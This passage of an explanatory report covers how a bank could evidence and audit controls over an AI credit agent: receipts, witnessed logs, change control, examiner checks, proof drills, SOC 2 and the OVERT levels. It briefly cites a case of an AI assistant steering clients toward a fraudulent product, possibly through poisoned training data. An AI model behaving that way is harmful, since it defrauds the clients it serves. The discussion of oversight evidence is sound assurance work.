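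A company also has to validate software for its own particular use. FDA gives the example of a system that manages drug production. Tests may show that the system meets its specification, but not that the instructions a plant has created in it contain the right calculations. Similarly, the software company's tests of the credit agent don't show that it works with the bank's policy, documents and settings.

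The FDA published final guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. It covers software that device manufacturers use in production or quality management, not the software inside a device. The manufacturer first identifies what the software is for, then asks whether a failure could foreseeably make a device less safe. If so, the software needs more rigorous testing. For lower risks, testers may explore the software without a detailed script and keep a short record of what they tried and found. The bank could likewise spend most of its testing time on the policy check and very little on a program that draws monthly charts.

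### Which changes make old test results obsolete

FDA's device inspectors examine change control, including changes to software, production processes and purchased materials. Their manual warns that poorly controlled changes to newly marketed devices often lead to complaints and repairs.

A 2022 law lets manufacturers of AI devices get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the application to sell the device. In guidance first finalised in December 2024, FDA asks for the plan to include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need a new review.

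Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines covers computer systems and dates from 2011. Under it, companies should consider audit trails on the basis of risk and review them regularly. From July to October 2025, the European Commission consulted on a stricter version and on a new Annex 22 about AI. Neither draft binds manufacturers, and the 2011 annex applies until a final revision replaces it. These annexes don't cover medical devices, where AI will come under the AI Act from August 2028.

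The draft of Annex 22 contains a useful rule on change. A company would have to assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and decide whether to test the model again. It would have to justify any decision not to retest. The bank could apply the rule as follows:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies to new decisions | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The policy limit moves from 40% to 38% | Tests of the old rule | Cases just above and below the new limit |
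| The supplier updates the language model | Measured error rates, and probably the reviewers' catch rate, because the new model may make different errors | Tests on stored documents, then planted errors |
| The bank edits the agent's instructions | Tests with the old instructions | The same tests as for a new model |
| The bank accepts a new type of payslip | Nothing for the old types, but no test covers the new one | Tests on the new type |
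| The bank redesigns the review screen | The reviewers' catch rate | Planted errors |
| The same software moves to a new server | Attestation quotes from the old server | A new quote and a short functional test |

After these changes, a receipt from March is still evidence of what happened in March, but the bank can't use test results from March to support decisions made by a different model in April.

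The bank could also write its own change plan. For example, it could accept a new model only if it misreads no more than 15 of 3,000 stored payslips, or 0.5%, and no more than 2% of any one type of payslip. No authority would approve this plan in advance, so the bank should give a witness a hash of it before testing, as with the list of planted errors. The plan must also cover what happens if the supplier withdraws the old model before the new one has passed. The 12 reviewers can't take on another 36,200 cases a month, so the bank would have to delay decisions.

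### Where AI varies more than a production line

A steriliser can be validated because a few measurements predict the result. If the temperature and time are within the tested limits, the microbes die. Nobody knows of comparable measurements for a language model that reads payslips. The model may read one payslip correctly and misread another that looks almost the same to a person.

Applications also change more than syringes do. Suppose the model misread 0.5% of payslips during validation. A large payroll company then introduces a new layout that comes to make up 2% of the bank's incoming payslips, and the model misreads half of those. The overall error rate rises to 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.5%, although nobody has changed the model, the policy or the settings.

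A monthly sample might miss this. If the bank checks 300 payslips, it should expect 1.5 errors before the change and about 4.5 afterwards. An alarm set at four errors would detect the change in only about 65% of months, and would go off by mistake in about 7% of ordinary months. The bank would do better to watch for unfamiliar layouts and send those payslips to a person until it has tested those layouts. The draft of Annex 22 similarly asks companies to monitor whether new inputs still resemble the data they tested the model on.

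The draft is much stricter about language models. For critical uses (those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity), it allows only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies shouldn't use generative AI or large language models for such work. A bank that applied this rule to lending could keep the affordability check but not an agent that decides applications.

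The rule makes results easier to reproduce, but a model that always gives the same answer could still misread the new payslip layout every time.

Medicine makers already rely on a variable process when people inspect vials of injectable medicine for particles by eye. They test these inspectors on sets of vials that include known defects, and retest them at intervals. The bank could test the language model in the same way, with a new set of difficult payslips every month and after each update. It would need to act faster on a bad result, though, because a faulty update can affect every application the bank receives that day, whereas an inspector's mistakes affect only the vials they inspect.

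## Assembling the evidence and having it tested

By April 2028 the bank's evidence about March is scattered. The receipts are in the log, the decisions are in the loan system, two witnesses hold the roots, and an outside auditor has the results of the planted errors. The bank should combine this evidence into one package each month without waiting for a request, because staff who assemble a file after a complaint already know which facts would hurt the bank and could leave them out.

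### The bank's package for March

The package could have seven parts:

1. **Scope statement:** every consumer credit decision that became official in the loan system from 1 to 31 March 2028, 41,200 in all.
2. **List of controls:** the policy check, logging and human review, each with the rule that requires it and the person responsible.
3. **Reference values:** the measurement of version 7.2 of the check, the hash of its rules, the versions of the agent and its model, and the signed approval of each.
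4. **Log proofs:** the 744 hourly roots, the witnesses' signatures, and the consistency proofs that connect one root to the next.
5. **Reconciliation:** the comparison of the 41,200 decisions with the 41,163 receipts.
6. **Exceptions:** the 37 decisions without a receipt, and every outage, emergency credential and failed test.
7. **Review-quality tests:** planted errors, blind second reviews, and the range of review times.

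A bank could easily misuse the scope statement to make its log look more complete than it is. A scope of "decisions submitted by the credit agent", for example, would exclude any decision that support staff entered by hand. The bank avoids this by defining the scope by effect, so that it includes every official decision, however it was entered.

Suppose the bank can explain 35 of the 37 exceptions. A database crashed at 14:34 on 9 March, and restoring the log from a copy made at 14:00 lost the receipts for 31 decisions. Support staff entered another four decisions with a correction tool that bypassed the check. In April the bank runs the check on all 37. One decline entered with the correction tool fails because the applicant's debt payments were only 38% of income, so the bank reopens that application.

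The bank then gives a witness a hash of the whole package, so the bank can't quietly replace the package later. It can still correct a mistake by issuing a second version that lists the changes.

The first page should state the result for each of the five claims:

| Claim | Result for March | What supports it | Whom the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant action has a record | False for 37 of 41,200 decisions | The reconciliation; the printing firm's count of letters | The staff who run the loan system; the printing firm |
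| Nobody has changed a record | No changes found since the first root that covered each receipt | Consistency proofs with two witnesses' signatures | At least one witness; the bank, for the time before each hourly root |
| The approved version of the check ran | All 41,163 reruns agree; 742 of 744 hourly quotes match, and two are missing | The auditor's own program; the processor's quotes | The sources of the income and debt figures; the chip manufacturer; anyone who can open the server |
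| The result governed the action | All 41,163 executed instructions match their receipts | Hashes in the receipts and the loan system; letters obtained from applicants | The staff who run the loan system |
| Reviewers could exercise judgement, and did | They caught 150 of 200 planted errors and overrode 40 of 200 correct proposals | Account permissions; records of opened documents; planted cases | The auditor who chose the cases; the reviewers, who may take less care with real ones |

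Since the first claim is false as written, the bank should instead claim that 41,163 of 41,200 decisions have a receipt. The evidence for two of the claims depends on the loan system, which the bank runs, so an examiner with little time should start there.

### How a regulator could test the package

Suppose an examiner from the financial supervisor visits in June 2028. She wants to know whether she would reach the same results without relying on the bank's choice of evidence.

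1. **Fix the list.** Before naming any case, she takes a copy of the loan system's decisions for March and records its hash. She compares the total with the printing firm's invoices.
2. **Choose the cases.** She takes the 37 exceptions, 20 other decisions at random from the loan system's list, and ten more from complaints and manual corrections.
3. **Set a time limit.** The bank has one hour to produce the receipts for the 30 cases that should have them, and three days for the complete files.
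4. **Verify the records.** She gets the roots directly from a witness and checks the signatures and inclusion proofs with her own software. She also changes one character in a copy of a receipt to confirm that the software rejects it.
5. **Rerun the check.** Her own program applies the 40% rule to the stored figures. She asks a few applicants for their original payslips and decision letters, because the bank could have altered its own copies.
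6. **Interview a reviewer.** With no manager present, she asks a reviewer to explain a case from that morning. The reviewer then shows her, on a test application, how to overrule the agent and how to stop it.
7. **Follow up the gaps.** For each gap, she records what is missing, who must fix it and by when. She later tests different applications that took the same route, because a completed file for the original applicant would show only that the bank had repaired that file.

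If an incident prompted the visit, the examiner should first preserve the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for this. The state of the running system and the text the model was given for a particular answer, which software rarely saves, disappear first. Logs and model files last longer. An examiner who spends the first day reading policies could lose the only copy of the text the model was given.

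### Proof drills

In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas proposed a smaller test in The Regulatory Review, the proof drill, in which staff from several departments reconstruct one recent case from records within a fixed time. An organisation can run drills itself, and a regulator can request one during a routine examination or after a complaint. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse their response to an attack because a written plan doesn't show whether people can carry it out.

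The finished file has four parts. For application 21764, in which a reviewer agreed to lend €9,000 instead of €15,000, they would be:

- **What happened:** the application, the agent's proposal, the reviewer's decision and the offer, each with its time.
- **The system in force:** the model version, its instructions and settings, and the approval of any important change.
- **What the decision relied on:** the payslips and credit report, with their sources.
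- **Responsibility and later changes:** who was in charge of review and escalation, what the monitoring showed that month, and why the bank changed anything afterwards.

The bank's receipts cover most of the first two parts. The fourth is easy to overlook because a receipt written in March can't contain the explanation for a change made in May.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a possible starting point for the time limit and would adjust it to the risk. The limit mainly tests whether the bank can find its records. The bank can't invent a receipt in that time, since the witnesses already hold the roots, but a manager could write a plausible explanation for a change and backdate it to May. The examiner should treat any document that no earlier root or timestamp covers as a statement made in June.

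A drill applies only where the AI's output changed a consequential step compared with the ordinary process. Bouzoukas would treat a bank's failure to produce a file as a sign of a weak control that the bank must fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

A drill on one random case has less than a one in a thousand chance of selecting any of the 37 decisions without receipts. Drills are a good way to test whether the bank can reconstruct a decision, but they are very poor at showing whether every decision has a receipt, so a supervisor also needs the full reconciliation.

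### Who may vouch for the evidence

Standards bodies classify a product's assessors by their relationship to it. The supplier is the first party, a customer is the second, and someone independent of both is the third. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes attestation from surveillance. Attestation here means a statement that someone has demonstrated performance. Surveillance addresses the question "What about assurances next week?" A certificate from January is an attestation, while the bank's monthly package is closer to surveillance.

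The bank knows most about its own operations and has the strongest reason to hide a failure. Its declaration is still useful because it names a person who can be held responsible if it is false. The software company can vouch for the agent it delivered and the measurement the agent should produce, but it wants to keep the bank as a customer and usually can't see how reviewers work. An auditor can examine both companies, but one of them normally pays the auditor.

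A witness can vouch only for the history of the log, so the bank would mislead people by advertising that an "independent witness confirms our oversight". The supervisor has no commercial interest and can demand documents, but if it examines 30 cases and finds no violation, it has not certified the other 41,170.

These parties also have access to different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its logs and instructions but not the inside of the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator often sees only the inputs and outputs and has to infer the cause, with much less confidence. The AI Act's powers to demand documents would help the regulator, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers have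 no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence. The bank should therefore agree with its supplier in advance on what the supplier will hand over, in what form and how quickly.

### SOC 2 reports

The bank may already have a SOC 2 report from the software company, in which a certified public accountant gives an opinion on that company's controls under standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Human oversight is not one of these categories.

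A Type I report gives an opinion on the controls as of one date, while a Type II report covers a period, usually six to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer (2022)). For both types, the auditor judges whether the company has suitably designed the controls and put them in place. For Type II, the auditor also judges whether the controls operated effectively and, as KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains, examines a sample of days from the period.

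Suppose an auditor applied both types to the bank's policy check. A Type I opinion dated 31 March 2028 could establish that the check existed that day and was designed to run before every decline. It would not cover 9 March. A Type II opinion for October to March would, but an auditor whose sample didn't include that day might never learn of the 31 lost receipts.

A Type II report is better evidence that a control ran, but it gives the bank an opinion about the whole period, not proof that the control ran on application 20931. The bank can use the report as evidence that the supplier manages its software competently, and rely on receipts for individual decisions.

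In October 2026 the AICPA also announced an AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Before relying on such a certificate, the bank should ask whether the assessor compares actions with receipts, because a review of business risk may not include that.

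### OVERT's four levels

OVERT, the open standard for evidence that AI controls executed, has four assurance levels. Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* describes what each one needs:

| Level | Requirement | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The operator declares its controls | A manager signs a statement that the policy check runs |
| AAL-2 | The controls act on live requests | The bank can show the check blocking an improper decline |
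| AAL-3 | The system signs and chains a receipt for each decision, but the operator controls the signing service | The bank's own server signs 41,163 receipts |
| AAL-4 | The signing service is outside the operator's control, and an independent assessor verifies the claim | Another organisation signs the receipts, and a third checks them |

The bank would probably reach AAL-3. Its witnesses sign the hourly roots but not the individual receipts, so they may not count as an outside signing service.

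AAL-1 consists of self-attestation, which is hard to reconcile with OVERT's own principle that self-attestation doesn't comply. If a company advertises "OVERT evidence" without naming the level, its customers can't tell whether they are getting anything more than self-attestation.

AAL-4 would make it much harder for the bank to sign a false receipt later, but the outside service can't sign anything for a decision that never reaches it. The bank would still need to compare its receipts with the loan system.

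Glacis, which sells software that controls AI systems and issues receipts, has a commercial interest in the OVERT standard. It wrote the first draft and maintains the tools for verifying receipts, according to its *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026). The methods are subject to patent claims, and OVERT's terms license them only to products that follow the standard. Glacis candidly places its own product at AAL-3 because the signing service runs alongside the operator's system, which means the company promotes a level that its product doesn't reach.

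The example receipt that Glacis publishes has two signatures, one from the operator and one from a "witness". An auditor should ask who holds the second key. If both keys are on the bank's servers, the second signature doesn't add independence.

Glacis describes AAL-4 as the level that regulators and insurers can rely on, but names no regulator that has asked for or accepted such evidence. Glacis' *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* says only that separating roles lets regulators cite the standard without endorsing a vendor. Before the bank pays for evidence in any format, it should ask which formats its supervisor can read.

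### Rival drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, a working document, to the IETF, and several companies and individuals have proposed formats for evidence about AI agents. *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), a draft from the company Certisyn, proposes a signed assessment of how an organisation governed its AI over a period, whereas OVERT produces a receipt for each decision.

The scheme covers eight areas, including logging, access control and incident response, and rates each at one of three levels:

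- "Documented" requires at least three months of evidence that policies exist and that someone is responsible for them.
- "Operational" requires six months of evidence that people use the controls.
- "Adversarial-ready" requires 12 months, with evidence that the controls withstand attacks and failures.

The organisation's overall rating is normally its lowest rating in any area. The issuer must not have installed or operated the AI systems it assesses, so the bank's software company could not rate its own agent.

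Hillier's Internet-Draft is not an adopted standard, and it carries the usual notice that others should cite it only as "work in progress". Internet-Drafts expire after six months, so this one will expire on 13 February 2027 unless he replaces it. Neither this draft nor OVERT gives the bank the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a European standard cited in the Official Journal. The bank can depend less on any one format by keeping the original fields and signatures, from which it can later produce whatever format its supervisor adopts.

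### How records change the work they describe

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping records for oversight changes how people work. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 idea that before a computer can track an activity, someone has to divide it into units the computer can record, and people then adjust their work to those units. For example, when employers began counting how often staff tapped their cards at the office door, some employees tapped in and left. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

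The researchers surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, in 21 countries. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed many records at once to meet performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. Almost half said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described employees as depressed or less focused.

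The respondents came from an online recruitment service, and most had five years' experience or less. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in banks, but the examples of evasion are credible.

At the bank, the log has a field for opened documents but none for a phone call to an applicant's employer. If managers and examiners look only at the log, a reviewer who makes such calls seems slow and may stop making them. The bank could let reviewers record other enquiries in their own words, and the examiner could use interviews to find work that still isn't recorded in the log.

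If reviewers at the bank changed records before an audit and then changed them back, both changes would remain in the witnessed log once a root covered them. An examiner could find them by searching for values that changed twice around the audit date.

### Audits as ritual

Repeated audits can turn into an exchange of standard documents. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' SOC 2 reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The magazine also reports that software vendors promise results within weeks or even hours, which pressures accountants to cut corners. A rushed auditor may accept the client's word without checking it.

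In unproven allegations against the compliance start-up Delve, anonymous former customers said that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

In response, the AICPA issued instructions in May 2026 to the accountants who review other firms' work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Under the instructions, reviewers should ask whether the time spent on an audit was reasonable. If the time looks doubtful, they should select several audits by different partners, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Checking one file is often not enough, because a copied report can look sensible by itself.

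A supervisor could compare packages from several banks in the same way. If three banks with different software listed the same exceptions in the same words, the supervisor would have good reason to visit all three. The supervisor can also make its tests less predictable by choosing the cases itself and submitting a few test applications under invented names.

These measures make it harder to pass with copied documents. They won't help if the supervisor never acts on what it finds, since banks would soon learn that failing a test has no consequences.

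### Costs for small deployers

Audit fees don't fall in proportion to the number of decisions. Scrut's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, from a company that sells compliance software, puts the fee for a Type I audit at $10,000 to $30,000. The invented bank decides about 494,000 applications a year, so a $30,000 fee would add about six cents per application. A small lender with 200 applications a month would pay $12.50 per application for the same audit, before counting its own staff's time.

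The small lender can use a simpler package. With 200 decisions a month, one employee can compare every decision with its receipt in an afternoon, and a person could review every decline. The lender could email each day's root to its auditor instead of paying for a witness service, and run one proof drill every three months. It should still keep full receipts for declined applications, because a wrongly declined applicant suffers the same harm whatever the lender's size.

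Software suppliers can also share the expense by building the enforcement point and the receipt format once for all their customers. But one fault would then affect every customer's evidence, so a supervisor should test the shared component more thoroughly than any single lender could.

The bank can also scale evidence to risk across its own systems. For example, a program that suggests which branch should call a customer back has little need for hourly witness signatures. This approach works only if the bank records its reasons for each choice before a dispute arises. Otherwise, it could call any inconvenient system low-risk afterwards.

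### Reasons to withhold evidence

Detailed evidence can expose trade secrets. Some respondents in a survey by Chappidi and colleagues worried that leaked records would help competitors, or that cloud companies would use the records for their own purposes. The researchers find these concerns understandable but argue that public policy or people's rights may outweigh them.

Much of the conflict is avoidable. An inclusion proof lets the bank disclose one receipt without showing the others, and salted hashes conceal the figures inside it. An examiner who needs the lending rules can read them at the bank's offices. Bouzoukas accepts redacted files and summaries as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. The bank should not decide alone what to redact, because it might delete the passage that shows the violation.

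Self-incrimination is a harder problem, because a bank that keeps excellent records gives its supervisor the evidence to fine it, while a bank with poor records may leave the supervisor unable to prove anything. EU law gives companies only partial protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but that the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to an admission. If courts applied the same approach to the AI Act, the bank would have to produce its receipts but might be able to refuse to say whether it had broken Article 26.

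The law can reduce the incentive to keep poor records by treating missing evidence as a violation in itself. It can also reward disclosure, as the AI Act does by requiring authorities who set a fine to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself and what it did to limit the harm. The bank that reports its 37 exceptions in April should therefore be better off than one whose examiner discovers them in June. Supervisors have to visibly treat the first bank better, or compliance officers will advise their banks to record less.

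### Whether authorities can do the checking

A supervisor needs people who understand cryptographic logs, lending rules and the work of human reviewers. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough staff with AI expertise, but governments can fail to do so, and private companies compete for the same specialists.

Most of the checking needs little labour. A program can verify 41,163 signatures and rerun a simple rule in minutes, and several authorities could share the program. Examiners still have to choose cases, interview reviewers and follow up gaps. If a supervisor has 50 banks and runs two proof drills a year at each, and every drill takes two working days, the drills would take 200 working days a year, or roughly one full-time examiner. Full examinations like the one in June would take far longer, so the supervisor would have to reserve them for banks with unexplained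 exceptions, many complaints or a failed drill.

This estimate assumes the shared program can read every bank's evidence, so a supervisor with few technical staff would gain more from requiring one receipt format than from demanding more evidence.
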